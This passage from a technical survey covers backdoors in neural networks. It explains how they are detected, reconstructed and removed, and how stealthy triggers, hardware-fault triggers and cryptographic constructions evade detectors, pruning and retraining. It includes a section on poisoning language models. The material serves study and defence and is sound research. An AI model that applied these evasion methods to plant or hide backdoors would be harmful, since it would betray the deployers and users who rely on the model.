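Here $\mu_D$ and $\mu_W$ are the averages of the clean and poisoned groups, $\varepsilon$ is the poisoned share of the class, and $\sigma^2$ is an upper limit on each group's variance in any direction. If 5% of a class is poisoned, the condition requires a gap between the averages of about $11\sigma$. Smaller gaps may also work, but the method can fail if a class naturally varies more in some other direction. In the two-channel example, the sum of the channels varies much more across images than their difference, so $v$ would point along the sum and miss the trigger.

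With 250 poisoned images in a class of 5,000, the backdoor worked on about 90% of triggered test images. Removing the outliers and retraining often brought the error rate on these images to within 1% of a cleanly trained network's. *SCRUB-FL* (2026) still uses a version of this score to identify suspected poisoned samples.

Both methods need the labelled training set with the poisoned samples still in it, so neither works on a model downloaded without its training data. They don't need trusted clean images, but the spectral method also needs an upper limit on the number of poisoned samples.

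### Reconstructing the trigger

With a model and a few clean images, a defender can search for a change to the input that acts like a trigger. Neural Cleanse, the method that Wang, Yao and colleagues introduced in *Neural Cleanse* (2019), searches in pixels. For each class $y_t$, it looks for a pattern $t$ and a mask $m$, which determines where the pattern replaces the image $x$:

$$\min_{m,t}\; \mathcal{L}\big(f((1-m)\odot x + m \odot t),\, y_t\big) + r(m)$$

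The first term is low when the network $f$ assigns the altered images to $y_t$, and $r(m)$ penalises large masks. If one class needs a much smaller pattern than the others, the defender suspects a backdoor.

Without the penalty, the search could succeed for any class by pasting in a picture of that class. *Isolate Trigger* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar problem even with the penalty: on face data, Neural Cleanse tends to generate a face instead of the trigger. Neural Cleanse also assumes that one fixed pattern works on every image, which is untrue of warps and per-image triggers.

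Wang, Mei and colleagues, in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* (2022), moved the search into feature space. In ResNet-18 networks with six kinds of backdoor, they used Shap to select the 3% of units in the last convolutional layer that mattered most to the backdoor. Most triggered images gave these units similar combined activation, whatever the picture showed, while clean images did not. The researchers describe the triggered activations as lying on a hyperplane:

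$$H = \{a \mid m \odot a = m \odot t\}$$

In this formula, $m$ selects certain units, $t$ gives their values, and the other units can take any value. In a layer of three units, fixing one at 5 leaves a plane. Fixing several units leaves a flat set with fewer dimensions, so "hyperplane" is a loose term here.

Their method, FeatureRE, searches jointly for the units to select and a small neural network that alters clean images so that their activations lie close to $H$. It limits how much the images can change and selects at most 5% of the units. FeatureRE reports a backdoor if setting those units to the values in $t$ makes the model classify more than 80% of clean images as one class.

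FeatureRE did much better than pixel-based reconstruction on triggers that vary between images. It detected all 20 CIFAR-10 networks backdoored with BadNets, 18 of 20 with WaNet and 19 of 20 with per-image triggers. The best results from four earlier reconstruction methods were 20, 11 and 4. FeatureRE wrongly flagged one of the 20 clean networks in each comparison.

FeatureRE repairs a network by flipping the sign of the selected units' activations. With ten clean images per class, this cut the average attack success rate from 96.76% to 0.26% across five combinations of attack and dataset, while clean accuracy fell by at most 0.6 points. The evaluation did not include robust accuracy, so it's unclear how many triggered images the repaired networks classified correctly.

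For WaNet, flipping 1% of the units left an attack success rate of 57.75%, but flipping 2% reduced it to 0.50%. Pruning the same 2% might not have worked, because flipping a unit changes the target logit by twice as much as pruning it. If a unit reaches 6 on triggered images and has a weight of 1.5 to the target logit, pruning it removes 9 points from that logit, while flipping it removes 18. The extra 9 points cancel contributions from other units, so flipping units that carry half of the trigger's effect could cancel all of it.

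### Other patterns that reach the same region

Many different images can produce similar activations, so a network trained on one trigger may also respond to others. Abad and colleagues tested this on ResNet-18 and VGG-19 networks with BadNets, blended-image, WaNet and per-image backdoors. For each clean image, they searched for a small change that would produce the target label and move the activations along $d$. They call these changes alternative triggers.

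On CIFAR-10, alternative triggers worked on 92% to 100% of images. They always worked against the ResNet-18 with a WaNet backdoor, while the original trigger worked only 60% of the time. Abad and colleagues then applied two defences, Neural Attention Distillation (NAD) and BAN, to ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10. BAN fine-tunes a network while disturbing its neurons. The table gives the attack success rates after these defences.

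| Backdoor | Original trigger, BAN | Alternative triggers, BAN | Original trigger, NAD | Alternative triggers, NAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets (patch) | 11.7% | 80.9% | 8.9% | 63.4% |
| Blended image | 9.4% | 87.5% | 7.9% | 79.1% |
| WaNet (warp) | 8.6% | 82.0% | 10.4% | 68.1% |
| Per-image trigger | 21.1% | 74.2% | 10.4% | 85.0% |

The success rate of most of the original triggers fell to about the 10% expected by chance, but the alternative triggers still usually worked. Fine-tuning networks on correctly labeled images containing the known trigger often had the same result. A defender who has reconstructed one trigger and trained the network to ignore it therefore can't assume the network is safe.

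It is less certain that the alternative triggers use the backdoor. Adversarial examples can also make a clean network, one without a backdoor, output a chosen label. Abad and colleagues checked that the original triggers didn't work on clean networks, but they report no search for alternative triggers on those networks. Without that comparison, we can't tell from the table how much of the remaining vulnerability comes from the backdoor. On CIFAR-10, before any defence was applied, an ordinary adversarial search that ignored $d$ succeeded about as often as the search that used it.

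They argue that following $d$ ensures that a change uses the backdoor. But $d$ may also point partly towards real images of the target class, and the region they define includes every activation vector that the network assigns to that class. It would help to know whether the altered images cluster with triggered images or with real target images. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) applied activation clustering to trigger-like patterns in unpoisoned networks. Silhouette scores did not distinguish sets containing these patterns from clean sets, perhaps because the patterns relied on ordinary features of the target class.

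The alternative triggers are also specific to each image. Abad and colleagues say that a single pattern that worked across many images and models would be the strongest evidence of a stable backdoor region. They leave the search for such a pattern to future work.

### Reconstructing the shift inside the network

Iwahana and colleagues try to counter the shift in activations without reconstructing any input pattern. The pruning experiment described earlier used their estimate of this shift, but their main defence uses it for fine-tuning. For each class $k$, they find the smallest vector $s$ that moves every clean image into that class when added to the last hidden layer. Ignoring biases, the problem is

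$$s_k^* = \arg\min_s \tfrac{1}{2}\|s\|_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad (w_k - w_j)^\top(\hat{x}_i + s) \ge 0$$

for every image $i$ and every other class $j$. Here $\hat{x}_i$ is the image's activation vector, and $w_k$ and $w_j$ are the weights leading to the two classes' logits. In the two-channel example, the smallest shift that brings every clean image to the edge of the target region is (1, −1). It has the same direction as the trigger's shift of (2, −2), but half its length.

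The defender suspects the class with an unusually short shift. On CIFAR-10, the backdoored class's shift was 2.35 to 2.92 standard deviations below the average over all classes, while the next shortest was never more than 0.55 below. In a clean network, the shortest shift was 1.48 standard deviations below the average. With a cut-off chosen for each dataset, the method identified the target class for all six attacks on all three datasets. It assumes there is only one target class.

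An experiment by Abad and colleagues seems to conflict with this result. They searched for small changes that would cause any wrong label, and the backdoor's target was among the least common outcomes. But they changed each image separately, so an image of a cat could move to a nearby class such as "dog". Iwahana and colleagues require one shift to work for every image. A shift that turns cats into dogs may do nothing to ships, but a backdoored network has learned a shift that works on every class. The target class can therefore be far from most individual images and still be the one reached by the shortest shift that works for all of them.

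To remove the backdoor, the defender fine-tunes the network to give clean images their true labels both with and without the estimated shift. This reduced the average attack success rate from at least 98.9% on each dataset to 2.4% on CIFAR-10, 2.4% on GTSRB and 0.4% on TinyImageNet. Clean accuracy fell by 1.5 points on CIFAR-10, 0.3 on GTSRB and 3.3 on TinyImageNet. The defender had 5% of the training data in these tests, and with 1%, average clean accuracy on GTSRB fell to 70%.

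The exact direction may not be essential. In another test, Iwahana and colleagues used the shift of a randomly chosen class at each training step, and the average attack success rate still fell to between 3.9% and 4.7% on the three datasets. TinyImageNet has 200 classes, so the backdoored class would have been chosen in only one of every 200 steps on average. Some of the benefit may therefore come from training the network to resist shifts in general.

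### When the two accounts differ on pruning

A backdoor in a single feature map is the special case of a direction that points along one channel. If most of the shift lies in a few channels that the clean task doesn't need, pruning those channels should remove the backdoor under both accounts. Four of the six backdoors that Iwahana and colleagues tested on TinyImageNet fit this description. In these four, pruning the 20% of channels with the largest estimated shift left attack success rates below 0.1% and lowered clean accuracy by 2.6 to 4.2 points.

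The predictions differ when the shift is spread over many channels or uses channels that the clean task also needs. Pruning a few channels would then leave much of the shift in place, and pruning more would damage clean accuracy. Removing the direction could still work, as it did in the vision transformers of Karayalçin and colleagues. On CIFAR-10, fine-tuning against the estimated shift was much more effective than using it to choose which channels to prune. This is only weak evidence for the direction account, because fine-tuning against random classes worked almost as well.

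The two accounts also differ on whether fine-tuning can restore a pruned backdoor. Fine-tuning on clean images shouldn't bring the backdoor back if pruning has removed the only maps that detect the trigger, but it may strengthen what remains if pruning has only shortened the shift. The BadNets backdoor on GTSRB, which returned when the pruned network was fine-tuned, fits the second case. The attack success rate can be near zero even when part of the shift remains. If the trigger must raise the target logit by 7 relative to the true class, a pruned network in which it still adds 6 would have the same attack success rate as one in which it adds nothing, but a much smaller change would restore the backdoor.

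## Why some backdoors leave no distinct feature map

Every method for inspecting feature maps depends on a difference between the network's activations on triggered images and on clean ones. An attacker can keep this difference small by choosing a trigger that resembles ordinary image content. An attacker can also choose a trigger that never appears in an image, which leaves the defender with no triggered images to compare with clean ones. Mathematical results also suggest that some backdoors would take too much computation to find, even for a defender who has all the weights.

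### Triggers that resemble ordinary features

A sticker used as a trigger is easy to find inside a network because little else in the data looks like it. In *Deep Feature Space Trojan Attack of Neural Networks by Controlled Detoxification*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2021) tested a trigger that makes a photograph look as if it was taken at sunset, which changes the pixels differently in each picture. Across nine classifiers, the attack succeeded on 85% to 99.9% of triggered images, and clean accuracy fell by at most 2.5 points.

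Even this trigger left an obvious trace when the networks were trained with ordinary poisoning. One network had learned only to associate a purplish tint with the target label. ABS, a scanner that raises one neuron's activation at a time to see whether the prediction changes, could detect the backdoor in that network. The researchers then trained the networks not to rely on such simple cues. Afterward, fewer channels had sharply higher activation on triggered images, especially in the early layers, but the number did not reach zero. The number of channels that were each enough to reconstruct a working trigger fell faster. ABS, Neural Cleanse and a third scanner all failed to detect the final backdoors.

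The count includes only channels whose change exceeds a threshold, so its fall doesn't mean that fewer channels carried the backdoor. Cheng, Liu and colleagues describe the final backdoor as a larger set of neurons that each change less. In the earlier example, 60 maps each add 0.1 to the "speed limit" logit. A threshold of 1 would exclude all of them, although together they change the label.

In *DEFEAT* (2022), Zhao, Chen and colleagues combined a faint trigger with training that kept the network's features for triggered and clean images similar. When they pruned 95% of the last convolutional layer of a VGG-16, leaving about 26 of 512 channels, the attack still succeeded more than 90% of the time, although clean accuracy had fallen to about 60%. If they pruned in Fine-Pruning's usual order, the remaining channels were the ones most active on clean images, so the trigger was evidently acting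 through features that the ordinary task also used. The shared-channel networks of Liu and colleagues had defeated pruning in the same way.

Zhao and colleagues computed the trigger to push images towards the target class, so it may work partly as a universal adversarial perturbation, which needs no backdoor. They don't report how often the trigger fools a clean network, which would show how much the backdoor adds.

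Defences that don't select channels have had more success, at least against the sunset trigger. Zhao and colleagues applied Neural Attention Distillation (NAD) to ResNet-34 networks trained on ten ImageNet classes. After 20 epochs, the sunset attack's success rate had fallen from 98.6% to 31.7%, and clean accuracy had dropped by less than one percentage point. The DEFEAT attack's success rate fell only from 99.0% to 80.0%. UNIT's activation caps had also worked well against a similar trigger that gives images a sunny look.

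Even a perfect repair would leave some errors on images with the sunset trigger. Networks with no backdoor correctly classified only 55% to 61% of CIFAR-10 images with this trigger, compared with about 92% of ordinary images.

A defender who controls training can also try to separate the features of poisoned and clean images again. *LFPD* (Guo, Demontis and colleagues, 2024) takes this approach against attacks that merge the two. It looks for matching details, such as corners, in pairs of training images and trains the network to give closely matching images similar features. Poisoned images share a trigger, so their features move together and away from those of clean images. The defender then flags the outliers and trains the network to forget them.

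On CIFAR-10, with 0.3% of the training images poisoned, this cut the success rates of three such attacks from 66–86% to at most 6.3%. Clean accuracy fell by no more than 1.4 points. Two earlier methods that look for separate groups of features found almost none of the poisoned samples.

These results are somewhat optimistic, because Guo and colleagues set the cut-off for outliers using the true list of poisoned samples, which a real defender wouldn't have. They also didn't test the sunset trigger or DEFEAT. Matching corners seems better suited to a patch or an overlaid picture than to a change in lighting.

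### Triggers outside the image

*Triggering Stealthy Feature Map Backdoors via Physical Fault Injection* (Hommes, Dankbaar and colleagues, 2026) describes a backdoor triggered by a hardware fault that changes one number while the network is computing. Trigger-activated change cannot be measured for this backdoor because no triggered image exists.

The researchers ran small MNIST and CIFAR-10 classifiers on a type of microcontroller common in embedded devices. Applying an electromagnetic pulse or briefly disturbing the power supply could change a single value in a feature map. The backdoored network gave the target label when that value appeared and otherwise worked normally.

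This backdoor's trigger is a single value in a single feature map, about as localised as possible, but the channel may look ordinary on every image the defender tries. The researchers compared faults at three depths using four detectors. One detector, STRIP, overlays other pictures on an input and flags the input if the prediction hardly changes.

| Detector | MNIST, input pixel | MNIST, first layer | MNIST, second layer | CIFAR-10, input pixel | CIFAR-10, first layer | CIFAR-10, second layer |
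|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | Found | Found | Missed | Found | Found | Missed |
| STRIP | Found | Missed | Missed | Found | Missed | Missed |
| Activation clustering | Found | Found | Found | Found | Missed | Missed |
| ABS | Found | Found | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed |

Neural Cleanse can succeed only if some change to the image has the same effect as the fault. Such a change is more likely to exist when the fault is in the first layer, where each value is a weighted sum of a few pixels. A value in the second layer depends on many first-layer values, so there may be no small change to the image that produces the faulty value.

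All four detectors date from 2018 or 2019, and none of them prunes the network, so the table doesn't show whether pruning would remove the backdoor. A defender could also look for a single activation with an unusually strong influence on one logit, without needing an image that triggers it.

The attack success rate was 100% in the hardware tests, but this counts only faults that produced the intended value. Electromagnetic pulses produced that value in 13% to 34% of attempts on MNIST and 5.8% on CIFAR-10. Disturbing the power supply changed the intended feature-map value almost every time. An attacker who can keep trying needs only one success, but may not get many attempts if the device classifies a passing scene only once.

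The attacker must also have tampered with the model beforehand, through poisoning or weight editing, and must be able to get close to the device. In the experiments, the program signalled when the targeted operation began. Hommes and colleagues say timing the fault would be harder without this signal, though still feasible.

Defenders can adapt STRIP by injecting the same fault during its tests. In the researchers' experiments, this version detected the backdoor almost perfectly but also rejected nearly all legitimate inputs. They think a better balance is possible.

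Another option is to protect the calculation itself. The chip performs each operation twice, disguising the numbers with a different random value each time, and raises an alarm if the results disagree. In 500 attempts against a protected copying operation, the alarm went off 21.4% of the time and no fault got through. Protecting the multiplications in a convolution turns one instruction into ten, which would slow the network roughly tenfold. The protection is also designed for a single fault, so several coordinated faults could defeat it.

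### What a proof of undetectability claims

A backdoor that evades four detectors might still be obvious to a fifth. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved a much stronger kind of statement, which covers every efficient detector, including those that nobody has invented yet. If $h$ is an honestly trained network, $\tilde h$ a backdoored one and $D$ a detector that outputs 1 when it suspects a backdoor, undetectability means that

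$$\big|\Pr[D(\tilde h) = 1] - \Pr[D(h) = 1]\big| \le \varepsilon$$

for every $D$ whose running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem. The bound $\varepsilon$ shrinks towards zero as the problem grows. A detector that flags 52% of backdoored networks and 50% of clean ones has an advantage of 0.02, which is nearly useless.

The claim depends on what the detector can examine. The first result applies to any classifier, but only against a black-box observer, who can submit inputs and read the outputs. This observer can't find even one input on which the backdoored and original classifiers differ. The result assumes, as most of cryptography does, that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Someone who reads the weights might well find the backdoor, because the construction isn't designed to hide it there.

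The second result covers a white-box observer, who has the weights, the architecture and the training data. The proof applies only to simple networks with one hidden layer of random features. The attacker runs the agreed training algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers the algorithm uses.

One version of this proof rests on the hardness of sparse principal component analysis. Suppose someone draws many lists of $d$ random numbers, either from an ordinary Gaussian distribution or from one with slightly more variance along a secret direction $v$:

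$$\mathcal{N}(0, I_d) \quad \text{or} \quad \mathcal{N}(0, I_d + \theta vv^\top)$$

Here $\theta$ is the extra variance, and only a few entries of $v$ are nonzero. Anyone who knows $v$ can measure the variance along it, which is 1 in the first case and $1+\theta$ in the second. An observer who doesn't know $v$ would have to search for it. If $d$ is 1,000 and 31 entries are nonzero, there are more than $10^{58}$ possible choices of those entries. The assumption is that no efficient algorithm can reliably tell the two cases apart when the extra variance is small enough.

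This is an extreme version of the problem with directions described in the previous section. The backdoor follows a definite direction, but no individual weight looks unusual, and methods such as spectral signatures cannot find it without also solving the underlying mathematical problem.

The proof assumes that the observer has no triggered inputs. For the white-box constructions, Goldwasser and colleagues note that anyone who has seen a single backdoored input can activate the backdoor on any other input. A defender who had both a backdoored input and its original could therefore recover the secret. The proof also describes what happens as networks grow, so it doesn't give a safe size for any particular network.

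It also does not cover most of the backdoors in this literature, which come from poisoned data. Goldwasser and colleagues expected data poisoning to remain detectable because spectral methods already find many such backdoors. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) proved a related limit on what poisoning can hide. If the network learns the rule for recognising triggers only from the labels of poisoned samples, a defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training procedure and learn the rule too. An attacker therefore cannot use poisoning to plant a rule that is too hard for such a defender to learn.

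Experiments on four language models were consistent with this. For a learnable rule, the attackers' models recognised triggers with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defenders' models with 85% to 93%. For a very hard rule, both stayed near the 50% expected by chance. But the theorem doesn't show how a defender could obtain the triggered examples. It also applies to reconstructing the rule, not to detecting or removing the backdoor.

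### Extending the theory to modern networks

Two papers from May 2026 tried to achieve white-box undetectability in networks used in practice. In *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026) worked with ResNet-18 and a vision transformer. They argue that every trained classifier already contains directions that separate its classes, and that an attacker can strengthen one of these instead of adding a new one. If so, a defender who found the direction would still have to decide whether it was planted or learned.

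The researchers conjecture, but don't prove, that no practical test can make this decision if the defender has no clean model for comparison. The earlier proof applies only when the weights come from a known random distribution and the secret direction is chosen at random, and neither condition holds here. A proof would probably require a mathematical description of how trained weights are distributed, which is an open problem.

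The table shows some of their results. Each attack targeted images of one class, and the researchers stopped pruning once clean accuracy had fallen by 5%.

| Network | Original class and target | Attack success, clean network | Attack success, backdoored | Attack success, after pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Basophil to eosinophil (blood cells) | 19% | 96% | 100% |
| ResNet-18 | Ship to truck | 33% | 93% | 93% |
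| Vision transformer | Basophil to eosinophil | 0% | 89% | 75% |
| Vision transformer | Lymphocyte to monocyte | 25% | 98% | 44% |
| Vision transformer | Car to truck | 91% | 95% | 95% |

The backdoor made a large difference in most of these cases but hardly any for cars and trucks, where the trigger already worked as an adversarial example on the clean network. Pruning usually failed, which is expected if the backdoor uses a direction that the classifier needs, but it was more effective in the lymphocyte case. Neural Cleanse found none of the 16 backdoors in the full set of tests.

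Eggen and colleagues conclude that no defence neutralised the attack without making the model unusable. But in one of their tissue-image tests, limiting the size of the weights cut attack success from 88% to 35%, not far above the 27% on a clean network. Some of the backdoored ResNets also lost five or more percentage points of clean accuracy, a drop that a user who knew the expected accuracy might notice.

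*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) gives a proof of undetectability for pretrained image classifiers, but it compares the backdoored network with a copy of the clean network that has random noise added to its weights. Eggen and colleagues point out that ordinary training doesn't produce such a network. The proof therefore doesn't rule out a test that recognises the added noise.

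### Defences that do not depend on finding the backdoor

A defender may be able to remove a backdoor even if it is impossible to detect. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to handwashing, which removes germs without anyone having to see them.

Their starting point is a method for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds and subtracts numbers modulo 100 but is wrong on a random 15% of inputs. To compute 37 + 45, the user picks a random number, say 80, and uses the program to compute 37 + 80, which is 17 modulo 100, and 45 − 80, which is 65. The program then adds 17 and 65 to get 82. Each of the three steps fails at most 15% of the time, so the result is wrong at most 45% of the time. Repeating the process with new random numbers and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely. The user never needs to know which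 inputs the program gets wrong. The duplicated calculations on the microcontroller use the same principle.

The researchers proved that similar methods can remove backdoors when the true labels are close to a linear function, a polynomial or certain other simple functions. But no one knows how to split the question "is this a stop sign?" into questions about random images whose answers can be combined to answer it. The researchers call their results preliminary evidence that the approach could one day work on real models.

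A simpler method makes several copies of an image, adds random noise to each, and averages the network's outputs. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that this can neutralise a backdoor if the trigger changes the image by much less than the noise does. An attacker who knows the noise level can choose a larger trigger, and adding more noise to counter this makes the classifier less accurate on clean images.

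Retraining is more reliable, provided the defender has trustworthy data. Eggen and colleagues note that fine-tuning for long enough will remove a backdoor, because it eventually amounts to training the network again. However, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that an attacker can rewrite any network as one of similar size that gives the same outputs but doesn't change under gradient descent. Retraining from fresh weights avoids this problem, although the architectural backdoor of Bober-Irizar and colleagues survived such retraining.

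A customer who can't afford to train a network could ask the provider for a mathematical proof that it ran the agreed algorithm on the agreed data. Producing the proof takes considerably more work than training. The customer must also supply or verify the random numbers, since the white-box attack changes only those numbers. If the agreed data contains poisoned samples, training the network as agreed will still plant the backdoor.

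Knowing where the data and the model came from is therefore as important as checking the calculation. A customer with a trusted record of the original file can detect any later edit to the weights by comparing the files, even if the feature maps don't reveal the edit. This comparison can't detect poisoning that happened before the record was made, which requires checks on the training data, and it can't prevent a fault in the device. The fault-triggered attack needs both a tampered model and a successful fault, so preventing either one stops it.
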